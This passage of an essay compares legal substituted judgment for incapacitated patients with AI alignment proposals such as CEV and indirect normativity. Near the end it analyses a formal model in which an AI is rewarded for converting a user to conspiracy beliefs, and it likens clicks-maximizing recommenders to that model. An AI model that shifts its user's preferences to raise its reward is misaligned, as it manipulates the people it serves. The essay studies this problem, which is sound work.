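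The second condition is that we "thought faster". In the example, a person plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but with another week to think would see and prefer a simple method that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky also uses the phrase to mean thinking smarter, as if the person's existing mental processes had more neurons or more computing power. He adds that the less the present person can understand the result, the greater the distance.

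Fred and the banana-lover both get what they were already after, but both conditions can go further. People can spend the extra week on moral arguments as well as on ropes, and the extra knowledge may concern their own motives. Yudkowsky doesn't say how much more the person should know, but the more recent version on Arbital has people know everything the AI knows and consider all the arguments. Megarry's patient, by comparison, knows what a competent solicitor would tell her.

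### Fred's wish to kill Steve

The third condition is that we "were more the people we wished we were", and it is the first to change the person's character directly. Yudkowsky says that everyone has parts of themselves, large or small, that they would change if they could. He explores this with Fred's feelings about a man called Steve. In a simple version, Fred has a deeply repressed desire to murder Steve but consciously believes that murder is wrong. Killing Steve on Fred's behalf would obviously not help Fred. (Yudkowsky notes that he would refuse to do it anyway, and is asking only whether it would count as help.)

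In the harder version, Fred has decided to kill Steve. When questioned, he says that Steve hurts other people and somebody has to stop him. Yudkowsky then supposes that we could look inside Fred's mind. We would find that Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes to grow into a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. This hope will get stronger over the years, even after he learns that celestial beings are a myth. We would also find that he actually wants to kill Steve because he hates him, and that he made up the rest to justify it. If we model a Fred with less hatred, he gives up the plan and is horrified by the man he used to be.

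Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve, and calls this a medium-distance result. He suspects that if people routinely edited their own minds, we would treat Fred's later regret much like his regret on opening an empty box, and call the distance short. So distance depends partly on which kinds of change people are used to.

As with Phillips and Wendler's patient who was afraid of needles, the standard for improvement here comes from the person. But that patient knew about his fear and had disowned it. Fred hasn't disowned his hatred of Steve, because he doesn't know that it is driving him. He has only a general belief about hatred, and the extrapolation supplies the diagnosis and the forecast of how he will develop. Fred is therefore closer to Ada if she had kept to the rule out of fear of losing her congregation, without realizing it. Phillips and Wendler's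 approach would not let her brother act on the theory that fear was her motive, but a CEV system could act on it if it were true and she would be ashamed to learn it.

Wishing to be a better person can make someone harder or easier to predict. A person who can't decide what sort of person to become may be uncertain about millions of smaller decisions as a result, which increases spread. The wish can also reduce spread. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, you can't choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City, but a nicer version of you would predictably move to Australia.

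### Growing up together

The fourth condition is that we "had grown up farther together". People normally change their minds around other people, so Yudkowsky doesn't want to extrapolate the person you would become by making all your decisions alone in a padded cell. A CEV system would have to model how people affect one another, partly for realism and partly because he thinks social life helps to make people nicer. It could leave out influences that people wouldn't want to count, such as whatever makes trash-talk television appealing. Its forecast would then exclude some of the things that would really shape people.

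Megarry's imagined patient, by contrast, has only her solicitor with her during the lucid interval. Broström and Johansson, who want a more idealized patient than Megarry did, mention other people mainly as a source of undue influence. Neither approach considers whether decades of conversation with her neighbors would improve her.

"Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" requires the procedure to count only the desires that Fred would want counted, so the system checks whether he wants a desire included before it works out what his volition recommends. This seems circular, because some version of Fred also has to decide what to include. Yudkowsky deals with a similar circle in defining wisdom. He starts with the definition you would choose if you knew more and thought faster, because asking what you would choose if you were wiser already uses the word. The person who fits that definition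 then gives a better one, and so on, with each round moving further from the present you. A final phrase, "interpreted as we wish that interpreted", refers to the system's ability to rewrite or replace its own procedure.

Yudkowsky told a reader that to "extrapolate" somebody, the system would approximate what would happen if someone reached into that person's mind and upgraded it. They might insert new knowledge, have the person think for a year, or see what the person believed after growing up for fifty more years. He wants the extrapolation to go far enough that people would realize with horror that some ordinary practice of theirs was a crime, as many people once came to see slavery. His list of candidates, only partly serious, includes keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. An extrapolation that stopped wherever people readily agreed would probably miss such mistakes,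 because people at the time find the practice normal.

The Arbital version extrapolates an individual in three core directions: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more reflectivity, which means knowing yourself better and, to some degree, controlling yourself better. It omits growing up together and replaces the wish to be a different sort of person with better self-control. According to the article, self-control raises the question of which parts of a person ought to control which others. In Fred's case, preferring his principle to his hatred seems easy. The choice would be much harder in Ada's case if her loyalty to her congregation conflicted with her doubts about its doctrine, because she might regard either as her better part.

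### The legal test on the same scale

Yudkowsky's scale needs one adjustment before it can take in the legal test. Distance runs from the person as they are now, but Ada is unconscious and can't understand anything. Taken literally, even the news that she has been in an accident would be at long distance for her. It makes more sense to measure from the person as she was just before she lost capacity. Restoring her capacity then adds no distance, since she had it. (For Joseph Saikewicz, who never had capacity, there is no earlier self to measure from.)

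Most of the judge's other changes give the patient information, and nearly all of these look short-distance. A patient who regained her memory of her own past would hardly dispute it. Learning that she will soon relapse may be painful, but she would easily see why she should sign the will now. D would have needed only a few minutes with a solicitor to see why her will no longer did what she wanted. If the solicitor reminds her of a relative she has overlooked and she agrees to include them, that change is also short-distance. If she listens and still leaves the relative out, her decision is unchanged.

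Several of Megarry's assumptions, such as the one that the patient keeps her religion and politics, barely change her. The allowance for feelings that would have faded also changes her little, because it is only a forecast of what she would feel today.

The hardest assumption to place is that she acts reasonably and ignores feelings "beyond reason". The mother who cuts out her son for forgetting her birthday would not readily agree to give him a share, but she might after a long talk about how she would feel if he did the same to her. That would make this a medium-distance change. If no amount of talking would move her, the judge is correcting her, not extrapolating her volition. In either case, the standard comes from the judge's idea of what is reasonable, whereas in the case of Fred and Steve it comes from what Fred wishes he were like.

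The legal test revises character no further than this. None of the judges in the previous section asked what sort of person the patient wished to become, or how her morals would develop over another fifty years. The law therefore has no counterpart to moral growth or to the third condition of CEV. It mostly makes short-distance changes, and Yudkowsky thinks human helpers should normally stop there too.

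### Informed preferences

CEV goes a long way past the legal test, but there are proposals in between. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things that designers might align an AI with:

1. the user's instructions, taken literally
2. the intentions the user expresses
3. the preferences that the user's behavior reveals
4. informed preferences, meaning what the user would want "if I were rational and informed"
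5. the user's interests or well-being, objectively speaking
6. values, meaning what the AI morally ought to do as an individual or society defines it

Following a person's instructions, intentions or revealed preferences involves no idealization of the person. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he wants a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. An AI that follows instructions gives him box A. An AI that follows intentions might give him box B, if it understands why he asked for A. Economists infer revealed preferences from choices. Gabriel objects that people make bad choices through ignorance or addiction, and that they learn to want less when they have had little. He gives no reason to think that behavior has authority just because it is easy to observe.

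Informed preferences are the fourth category, and the first to involve a hypothetical choice. The idealization improves only the person's information and instrumental rationality, which is skill at choosing means to whatever ends one has. Fred would therefore get the diamond, and the banana-lover would get the three ropes and the teddy bear. But Fred might also get efficient help with killing Steve. Gabriel follows the philosopher David Hume in holding that full information and instrumental rationality are compatible with any end, including harming oneself or others, so an AI aligned in this way may still need limits on what it may do. The idealization does not itself make Fred less hateful, so his plan would survive unless the information included the truth about his own motives and this changed his mind.

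Some philosophers think that rationality also applies to ends, so a person who spends his life counting blades of grass, at the cost of his health and relationships, is irrational even if he counts them very well. Gabriel thinks this view is too contested to guide an AI. He mentions CEV only in a footnote to his discussion of how to combine many people's views, not under informed preferences. That placement is reasonable, because CEV idealizes much more than information and means-end reasoning, and it includes a method for combining different people's volitions.

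### Indirect normativity

Indirect normativity is meant to avoid listing improvements to the person. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Christiano (2012) took the term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and tried to make the idea precise in *A formalization of indirect normativity*.

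*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a personal essay, describes how Christiano's proposal works. The AI's designers make a mathematical model of a single human brain and specify an environment in which that brain will spend centuries reflecting on what is good. The AI's goal is whatever utility function (a rule that scores possible outcomes) the brain comes up with. As the essay points out, this defines the goal without providing a way to compute it, just as the number of primes below 2^(2^100) is definite although nobody could count them. The hope is that an AI could estimate the answer well enough to act on it.

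This proposal idealizes the person's situation. The modelled person has far more time than anyone has ever had, in surroundings designed for thinking. Nobody inserts facts or reduces his hatred, so any improvement in his character has to come from his own reflection. If Fred were the person modelled, he might forgive Steve in the first decade, or he might spend three centuries deepening his grudge. The proposal also sets no limit on how far he can change, so he could become incomprehensible to his original self.

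Christiano did not think this was an adequate solution to controlling AI. He claimed that, as far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, a reply to a related post of his, objects that he had formalized only how to hand the problem safely to simulated humans. It proposes instead to find out how human decision-making works, idealize it by its own criteria, and give the AI the result. The objection seems fair as a description. Christiano specifies a definite procedure but leaves the simulated person to find the improvements, while Yudkowsky names the improvements he wants but leaves the computation to the AI.

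The table compares these proposals with the legal test. The last column applies Yudkowsky's scale to all four.

| Proposal | Information | Reasoning | Character and aims | Likely distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substituted judgment, on Megarry's assumptions | Her past, her prognosis and a solicitor's advice | Her own, once restored | Kept, except for feelings "beyond reason" | Short, with rare exceptions |
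| Informed preferences | The relevant facts | Better at choosing means | Kept, unless the facts change them | Short or medium |
| Indirect normativity, as Christiano formalized it | Whatever the person works out or finds | Centuries of reflection | Whatever the reflection leads to | No fixed limit |
| CEV | Much more, up to all that the AI knows | Faster and smarter | Closer to who the person wishes to be | Medium, sometimes long |

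For information and reasoning, these are clearly differences of degree. The steps are gradual for character too, although a difference of kind might seem more likely there. Megarry's judge ignores an extreme grudge, Phillips and Wendler's surrogate ignores a fear that the patient had disowned, and a CEV system ignores a hatred that Fred would disown if he knew about it. Someone who accepts the first two needs a reason to reject the third, and the obvious candidate is that Fred has never agreed with this account of him.

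### Where people disagree

CEV applies these changes to everyone now alive, then looks for what their extrapolated volitions have in common. Yudkowsky calls this coherence, meaning strong agreement between many volitions that are neither spread nor muddled, without strong disagreement from others. Coherence depends on the strength and clarity of preferences as well as how many people hold them, so a weak and muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10 per cent.

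Yudkowsky expects extrapolation to remove some disagreements by itself, such as those that exist only because people have guessed differently about the facts, reasoned badly about a problem, or acted on impulses they would rather not have. But the system must not force agreement where there is none. Humanity may turn out not to want anything in the relevant sense, in which case the attempt should fail visibly and safely. Where the future depends on choices people haven't made yet, the system should leave their options open.

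The system may need agreement on only a few large matters. In an example on Arbital, nearly everybody's extrapolated volition opposes being turned into paperclips, but people still disagree about the best pizza topping. The AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of topping. If the extrapolation showed no coherent wish even to avoid becoming paperclips, the most likely explanation would be that the designers had defined volition badly.

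A large majority could agree on something horrible, such as a world in which they have rights but are allowed to hurt artificial people. One safeguard described on Arbital gives the extrapolated volition of the AI project's contributors a single yes-or-no vote on the outcome. If they reject it, the system extrapolates everyone again, leaving out any part of them that would disregard other people's welfare if given unchecked power. If the contributors reject that result too, the system shuts down.

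Yudkowsky added a further correction to the article in 2023, after an objection from Thomas Cederborg. It concerns Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which different views bargain over an outcome and each can use its limited influence on what it cares about most. In Bostrom's original proposal, if the bargaining fails, each party has a random chance of becoming dictator. If 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and heaven counts as +1 and hell as −100, then a random dictator is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 to everyone else, which is slightly worse than getting nothing. They would do better to hand over the whole future in exchange for not being tortured. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to reject random dictatorship as the fallback. He also wrote that humans at their present level of intelligence probably shouldn't try to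 implement CEV.

### Why distant selves get a veto

Distance, like disagreement, is a reason for caution about acting on extrapolated volitions. Yudkowsky says that if we were extrapolated far enough, we might become too powerful and alien for our present selves to understand. In his example, there is an 80 per cent probability that these distant selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for no reason we could comprehend. That may not be a good reason to encourage people today to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

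Yudkowsky's rule is that distance and spread should weaken "do this" much faster than they weaken "don't do that". Steering humanity away from a narrow set of futures takes less agreement than steering it into one, and more distant selves can give the warning when the set to avoid is narrower. This makes sense if the extrapolation may be wrong, because a mistaken ban on destroying cheesecakes would do people very little harm, while a mistaken command would rearrange their lives around something they don't understand.

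However, a prohibition can be as disruptive as a command. If our distant selves decided that sending children to school was a crime, their veto would upend daily life for most families. Yudkowsky's reference to narrow sets of futures helps here, because a world without schools is a very large change and should require more agreement. But he doesn't say how to measure a prohibition's narrowness, and the same policy can look narrow or broad depending on how one describes it.

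Yudkowsky changed his mind about the status of the rules on coherence and influence before the paper came out. CEV is supposed to be a starting procedure, and its most important output may be a better procedure to replace it. He realized that if replacing it needed the same broad agreement as any other large change, people might never get away from the programmers' first attempt. He therefore moved the rules into a list of optional features for a world that people might like to live in, and said that they belonged in the starting procedure only if they didn't make it too hard to change. He did not give up on vetoes altogether. In the answers to questions at the end of the paper, he describes a rule he would accept, under which the system extrapolates until people's medium-distance wishes agree with one another and don't interfere with long-distance vetoes.

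## What if the person has changed, or never had capacity?

Any hypothetical choice has to start from a particular person. A surrogate using substituted judgment usually starts from the patient as she was before the accident or illness, while an extrapolated-volition system starts from the person as they are now and predicts what a wiser version of them, who has never existed, would want. Ada's brother has little trouble here, because Ada didn't change between calmly refusing blood and the crash. But some people have never had capacity, so a surrogate has no earlier, competent version of them to start from. Others have changed so much that a surrogate has to decide which version of them to consult.

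### A will for a woman with no record

In *Re C* (1991), an English court had to deal with the property of a woman who had never had capacity and so had never made a will. Under Megarry's assumptions, the judge had to consider the actual patient. But according to Lewison's 2009 review of the case, Mr Justice Hoffmann found that the record of her preferences and personality was blank. He therefore treated her as a "normal decent person" who would have followed the "contemporary standards of morality". He said a court should assume at least this of anyone unless there is evidence to the contrary.

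This assumption is generous, but it imputes values to the woman instead of finding them. Megarry could have been wrong about D when he rewrote her will, since a letter might have shown that she had fallen out with the daughter she once favored. No such evidence could have shown that Hoffmann was wrong about C, because she had never formed a view. He supplied the values himself and then worked out what they implied. Two patients who had never formed views, and who had similar relatives and the same amount of money, would get the same will. A century earlier, a judge applying "contemporary standards" would have attributed different opinions to C, for instance about relatives born outside marriage.

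In Hoffmann's defense, the statute required him to imagine her choosing, and someone would inherit her money whatever he did. The result is still odd compared with the case of a patient who has a known history of choices. *Statutory Wills* (Curtice, Harding and Milward, 2017) describes *Re JC* (2012), in which JC, a man with dementia and an estate of £3.5 million, had four biological children. He denied being the father of one, had little contact with two others, and had never met the fourth, who went to adoptive parents soon after birth. She asked the court for a will that divided the estate equally, arguing that this would be the right thing to do. The judge replied that JC had spent his whole life doing "precisely 'the wrong thing'" in his relationships. He thought JC would have preferred to die without a will, which would have left her nothing, so he made a will with the same effect.

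The judge in *Re JC* was applying best interests, but he thought that standard contained a strong element of substituted judgment, so the case can still be compared with *Re C*. JC's neglect of his children counted because he had shown it while he had capacity. C had never had capacity and so had no such record, and the court attributed to C a better character than JC's.

Since the 2005 Act, English judges no longer have to imagine the person in a lucid interval, which Lewison called "mental gymnastics". He thought a judge could instead consider how the person would be remembered, because many people have an interest in their family remembering that they did the right thing. This partly revives Hoffmann's decent person standard, but a judge who reasons this way can admit that the standard comes from outside the patient.

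### John Storar's transfusions

New York's highest court refused to imagine a choice for a patient like C. In *Eichner v. Dillon* (Wachtler, 1981), the court decided two cases together. One of them, *Matter of Storar*, concerned John Storar, a fifty-two-year-old man with a mental age of about eighteen months. He had lived in a state institution since he was five, and his mother, a seventy-seven-year-old widow, visited him almost every day. He had terminal bladder cancer and was steadily losing blood, so doctors transfused two units every eight to fifteen days. They expected him to live for three to six months.

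After a transfusion John had more energy. He could feed himself, shower, walk and run, and he went back to stealing cigarette butts and trying to eat them. But he disliked the needle and didn't understand what it was for, and the transfusions seemed to increase the clots in his urine, which distressed him. Staff sedated him beforehand. His mother asked them to stop the transfusions. She wanted him to be comfortable, and because he tried to avoid them, she believed he would want them stopped too.

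Two lower courts agreed with Mrs. Storar, but Wachtler reversed them after John had died. He wrote that it was unrealistic to ask what John would want if competent, since he was "never competent". An expert witness had compared the question to asking "if it snowed all summer would it then be winter?" Wachtler decided that the law had to treat John as an infant. A parent can choose between reasonable treatments for a child but can't refuse all treatment for a life-threatening condition, so Mrs. Storar couldn't refuse the transfusions. He accepted an expert's comparison of the transfusions to food, because they couldn't cure the cancer but could prevent an earlier death from another cause.

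The companion case had the evidence of the patient's wishes that was missing here. Brother Joseph Fox, an eighty-three-year-old member of a Catholic order, was on a respirator in a permanent vegetative state. He had discussed the Quinlan case with his community in 1976 and said he would want no such "extraordinary business" for himself, and repeated this a couple of months before his last operation. The court let his superior stop the respirator. Wachtler didn't need a hypothetical in this case either, because Brother Fox had already made the decision himself.

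I think Wachtler was right about the hypothetical.

 

No fact about John could have shown what he would want if he were competent, because a man who had lived fifty-two years with ordinary abilities would have had a different life and different concerns. A Massachusetts court had applied substituted judgment to Joseph Saikewicz, who was in much the same position, and based its answer mostly on how the treatment would feel to him. A court can consider that without imagining what he would choose if he were competent.

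It is less clear that John's case had to follow the rules for infants. Judge Jones, dissenting in part, listed trial court findings that Wachtler left out or softened. Staff had recently had to tie down John's arm to keep him from pulling out the needle, and since the transfusions began he had seldom left his room. His mother was closer than anyone else to feeling what he felt. No court had found that the blood would lengthen his life. Jones would have let her decision stand.

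The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests a position between Hoffmann's and Wachtler's. Someone who can't make a medical decision may still have what the entry calls the starting points of one. For example, a woman with a mild intellectual disability might love dancing, and one of her two possible treatments might leave her unable to dance. Her surrogate should reconstruct her point of view, even under the best interests standard. He need not treat it as decisive, because she may not realize that something she wants would destroy other things she values. For infants and people with very severe brain damage, the entry says, there is no point of view to reconstruct. John had a few strong likes and dislikes, and his mother and the court disagreed about whether these amounted to a point of view.

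CEV faces the same difficulty because it includes everyone alive. To extrapolate John's volition, a system would have to give him language, memory and reasoning before it could tell him anything. It could not then make him more the person he wished to be, because he had no wishes about what kind of person to be. Nearly everything in the result would come from the procedure, much as it would for Yudkowsky's potted plant.

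### Margo and her directive

A surrogate for someone with dementia may face conflicting wishes. The best-known example is Margo, whom the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed in his 1993 book *Life's Dominion*. Bae (2018) recounts in *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients* that a medical student got to know Margo when she had advanced dementia and described her as "one of the happiest people I have known". Dworkin asks us to imagine that, years earlier, she had signed a directive refusing everything except palliative care if she developed dementia, because she thought such a life would lack things she considered essential, including self-awareness. Suppose Margo now catches pneumonia that antibiotics would probably cure.

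Under the usual order of standards, Margo's surrogate follows the directive and lets her die. That order suits permanently unconscious patients, who have no present wishes that could conflict with their earlier ones. But Margo enjoys her days and seems to have a strong interest in living longer.

Dworkin thought Margo's earlier wishes should prevail. On his "integrity view", we respect people's choices, even bad ones, because this lets them shape their lives around their own convictions. Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, rejects the explanation that people usually know their own interests best, because we also let them do what they themselves think is bad for them. A smoker who wishes he didn't smoke may carry on, and a patient may give up treatment so that somebody else can have it. If the explanation he rejects were right, Margo's directive would carry little weight,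 since she signed it without any experience of dementia.

Only someone with a general ability to direct their own life has the right to autonomy. Dworkin distinguishes this ability from the capacity to make a particular decision, which can vary from one task to the next. A patient whose demands constantly contradict one another, or express no coherent character, has lost the general ability, so respect for autonomy doesn't require following her present demands. But Margo had the ability when she signed her directive, and how her life ends is part of the life she was shaping. Dworkin calls her authority over her later self precedent autonomy.

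He supports it with a case close to Ada's. A Jehovah's Witness signs a document forbidding a transfusion even if he later begs for one. If his resolve fails at the last moment and he pleads for blood, Dworkin would give it to him, even if he will be appalled tomorrow. But if an accident has deranged him, and he demands blood but will later recover his reason and be horrified, Dworkin thinks that giving him the blood would violate his autonomy. He will regret the transfusion in both cases, so Dworkin explains the difference by whether he was still in charge of his life when he asked for blood. The man who lost his resolve was, and the deranged man was not.

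The Witness's case is a weaker guide to Margo's than it seems, because he will recover and have to live with what his doctors did, whereas she will never recover and regret being given the antibiotics. Dworkin says that the expected regret matters only because it confirms that the Witness never changed his mind. But our reaction to the example may depend on his having to live with the result.

### Dresser's objection

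In a 1986 article summarized by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rebecca Dresser objected that a surrogate's decision can affect only the present and the future. On this view, it may be a pity if Margo's earlier wishes go unfulfilled, but fulfilling them now does not benefit the current patient.

Dworkin's answer depends on distinguishing experiential interests from critical interests. Experiential interests are interests in how life feels, and they expire. There is no point in giving a grown woman the dolls she enjoyed at six. Critical interests are interests in what a person values becoming real, whether or not she experiences it. If a sailor cared about his wooden boat, we can still look after it for his sake after he dies. Margo's interest in avoiding what she saw as the indignity of dementia is a critical interest, so her surrogate can serve it even though she no longer understands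 it.

The boat example shows that people can act for the sake of a past interest, but not how much that interest weighs against a present one, because keeping a boat in good repair doesn't require anyone to die. Dworkin also has to claim that the interests Margo chose for herself when she had autonomy remain her most important ones.

Dresser also doubted that Margo's earlier wishes are still hers. On a common theory of personal identity, a person survives only if enough of her psychology continues, so severe dementia might replace Margo with somebody else. Her directive would then be one person's instruction to let another die. Dworkin believed that identity survives even the most serious dementia, but conceded that many of his conclusions would fail if it didn't.

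Other philosophers defend the earlier self without relying on full continuity. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argue that if the later individual is no longer a person, the earlier one has something like a property right over her, like the one people have over their own corpses. Jeff McMahan accepts that the same individual survives but thinks her concern for her future self should weaken as the psychological ties do. He still gives priority to the earlier self, partly because he doubts that a severely demented patient has a strong interest in living. The comparison with a corpse is hard to accept when the patient can enjoy an afternoon in the garden, and McMahan's doubt would need a good deal of support for a patient as happy as Margo.

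### Patients who still value things

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), Agnieszka Jaworska accepts much of Dworkin's framework but challenges his claim that demented patients can no longer generate critical interests. She also challenges a premise of his argument from autonomy, that autonomy is a single ability. She divides it into holding values and working out how to act on them. Alzheimer's disease can destroy the second ability while leaving much of the first. A patient in the middle stages may be too confused to plan a visit to her daughter but still care deeply about her family.

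Suppose this patient once prized independence above everything and refused in advance any treatment that would prolong her life with dementia. She has lost that commitment but is still attached to her family, which gives her a reason to go on living. Dworkin would uphold the refusal because she can no longer run her own life. Jaworska thinks that she still has values and that her surrogate should help her act on them, as he might help her find her glasses.

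Jaworska's argument about values applies to Margo only if she values something, and the student's description leaves that open. Margo is happy, but she may only be enjoying what is put in front of her. Seana Shiffrin requires less. She thinks that controlling one's experience through one's own choices deserves protection, whether or not values lie behind those choices. In later work described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Jaworska argues that survival can outweigh the earlier person's wishes even when the patient is no longer a person. She says a few years of senility can do only limited damage to the story of an otherwise successful life.

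Jaworska has the stronger argument about patients who clearly still care about something. Dworkin thought choices should be respected because they express a person's convictions, and it would be strange to ignore those convictions because the person needs help acting on them. For patients who have only enjoyment left, the dispute is about how much a life story matters compared with being alive, and neither side has an argument that should do much to persuade the other.

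Extrapolating from the present Margo does not avoid this dispute. If a system gave her more knowledge and faster thought, it would restore much of what dementia took from her, and she might well become horrified at her condition again. The system would also have to make her more the person she wishes to be, but Margo before dementia and Margo now wish to be different people.

### When the helper causes the change

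Dementia changes people without any purpose, but an AI assistant may change what its user wants because doing so raises its score. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formally models this problem.

The analysis starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that learns from rewards. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) that scores the step from state s to s′ by action a. The agent looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. R never changes, so using it to represent a person's preferences assumes that those never change either.

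Carroll and colleagues add a set of cognitive states, written θ. Each θ includes everything that affects how the person judges things, such as beliefs, emotions and preferences, and has its own reward function R_θ. An action can change the person's θ as well as the state of the world. If one policy is best under every θ the person could reach, it doesn't matter which θ's reward function is used. Otherwise, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous.

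In their main example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. In his natural state, Bob hates conspiracy theories and scores the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer who scores each later one at +100. If the AI stops, he returns to his natural state. In that state, he wants the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a believer, but as a believer he wants the AI always to show them.

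Suppose the designers score every step by Bob's opinion at the time and count doing nothing as zero. Over two steps, converting him scores −100 + 100 = 0, the same as doing nothing. Over three steps, it scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the best policy is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time have an objective close to this one.

Scoring everything by Bob's initial opinion protects him if he starts in his natural state. But if he was already a believer when the AI learned his preferences, the policy that scores best keeps him one. If he recovers by chance, the AI pushes him back. Serving a person's earlier preferences can also cause him to lose them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an AI that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes one. He then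 finds that he hates the life, but the AI keeps him in it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to whose values should count.

| Objective | Whose values count | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Gives almost free rein to manipulation |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in old values or make the later person miserable |
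| Natural shifts | The person as they would have developed without the AI | Rules out helping them do better than that, and can still lead to unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | Still rewards quick influence such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
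| ParetoUD | Every version the person could reach | Often permits only inaction |

They list CEV under privileged reward, with the extrapolated person as the chosen version. The fit is loose, because their model covers only cognitive states the person could actually reach, and they acknowledge that these may not include the states people aspire to. CEV justifies its choice of version by appealing to moral growth, but the mathematics provides no way to check that justification. Bob's numbers could also be those of a man who dreads his first piano lesson and then comes to love playing. Most people would object to the AI's influence on Bob but welcome it for the pianist.

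Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, which tries to avoid choosing between versions of the person. The AI may follow a policy only if every version likes it at least as much as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one for which no other passing policy is better for some version and worse for none. For Bob, only inaction passes. For Margo, the rule would permit playing her music if her earlier self had no objection. It would forbid the antibiotics, because the woman who signed the directive preferred no treatment. Margo would then die of pneumonia, even though the rule is meant to leave no version of her worse off. The rule uses inaction as its baseline, but at a bedside inaction can be the most drastic option. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline is hard to define in practice and that their rule risks favoring inaction.

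The model has no equivalent of capacity. A deranged person's θ and a lucid person's θ both count as reward functions, and designers who want to treat them differently must add the distinction themselves. Dworkin and Jaworska disagree about where to put the threshold, but both can explain why some changes of mind cancel an earlier decision and others don't. Adding a legal test of capacity would help the model with a deranged user. It would not help with Bob, who can still understand, retain and weigh information after his conversion, because the problem in his case is how he came to want what he wants, which the test does not examine.

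Courts sometimes look at where a wish came from. Curtice and colleagues describe *Re M* (2009), in which a childless widow moved in with a man called Z and his family, and soon made a will leaving him everything. Over four years she transferred at least £177,041 to Z, who could not properly account for it. After the money had gone, the judge weighed the facts of her particular case and ordered a new will that left Z nothing and restored her earlier plan to divide the estate between charities and a neighbor.

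Designers can use the formal model to check for influence before they deploy a system. Carroll and colleagues compare how a person's values would develop under the AI's policy with how they would develop if the AI did nothing. If every policy that is best under an objective changes that development, the objective creates an incentive to influence the person, and designers can look for a different objective. But to make this comparison, they must already know which cognitive states are possible and how people move between them. For a real user, they would have to learn this from the user's behavior, some of which the AI may already have influenced.

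## What evidence do courts, families and prediction software use?

Ada's brother has plenty of evidence of her wishes, including her two refusals and her thirty years as a Witness. Most surrogates have less evidence, or evidence that conflicts, such as a remark the patient made after a funeral and the way she now pushes the nurse's hand away.

### What a judge may consider

In English law, section 4(6) of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires the decision-maker to consider the patient's wishes, feelings and convictions, and anything else she would probably take into account if she had capacity. Relevant statements that she wrote while she had capacity deserve particular attention. Under section 4(7), the decision-maker must also consult, where practicable and appropriate, anyone the patient has named for the purpose, the people who care for her or take an interest in her welfare, and any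 attorney or court-appointed deputy. He asks what they think would be best for her, and especially what they know about her wishes and values, so a daughter with no power to decide can still provide the most important evidence.

American courts made their own lists. The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts drew one up in *Matter of Guardianship of Roe* (1981), which concerned Richard Roe III, a twenty-one-year-old with schizophrenia. He had begun abusing alcohol, marijuana and LSD at school, and by 1980 he was in a state hospital facing charges of attempted robbery and assault. He refused antipsychotic drugs, as he had many times before. The trial judge traced this to his bad experiences with illegal drugs, which had led to a car accident. The guardian ad litem, who represented Roe's interests in court, argued that he had also accepted some teachings of Christian Science, but the judge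 disagreed.

Roe's father, as his guardian, wanted the power to consent to forcible medication once his son came home. Chief Justice Hennessey ruled that, outside an emergency, only a judge could order it, using substituted judgment. The judge must make a finding on each of six factors, with the reasons for and against treatment, and then weigh them:

- Roe's express preferences about treatment
- his religious beliefs
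- the effect on his family
- the probability of harmful side effects
- the consequences of refusing treatment
- the prognosis with treatment

Only Roe's preferences and religion are directly about what he thinks. The side effects and the prognosis would be much the same for another patient with his illness. The judge can treat them as evidence of what Roe would choose only by assuming that he wants roughly what other people want. The effect on his family is some evidence of his choice if he cares about them.

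Under the ruling, a judge gives great weight to a preference that Roe expressed before he had a guardian, when he was presumably competent. The judge can discount it if Roe lacked the capacity for such a decision at the time, or if, "upon reflection and reconsideration", he would not act on it in his changed circumstances.

That exception is a little like extrapolated volition, since it depends on what the ward would decide after more thought. But the reconsideration has to concern a change in his circumstances. Suppose a truck driver refused a drug because it made him drowsy, and he has since retired. A judge could reasonably find that he would now reconsider. The exception doesn't help Ada's brother in this way, because she refused blood knowing that she might one day die without it. The wording is loose enough to abuse, though. A judge who thinks a refusal foolish can't ignore it on that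 ground, but may be tempted to find that the ward would have changed his mind on reflection.

Roe's present objections matter too. Even if he lacks capacity, the judge must give his stated preference serious consideration.

### Mary Hier's resistance

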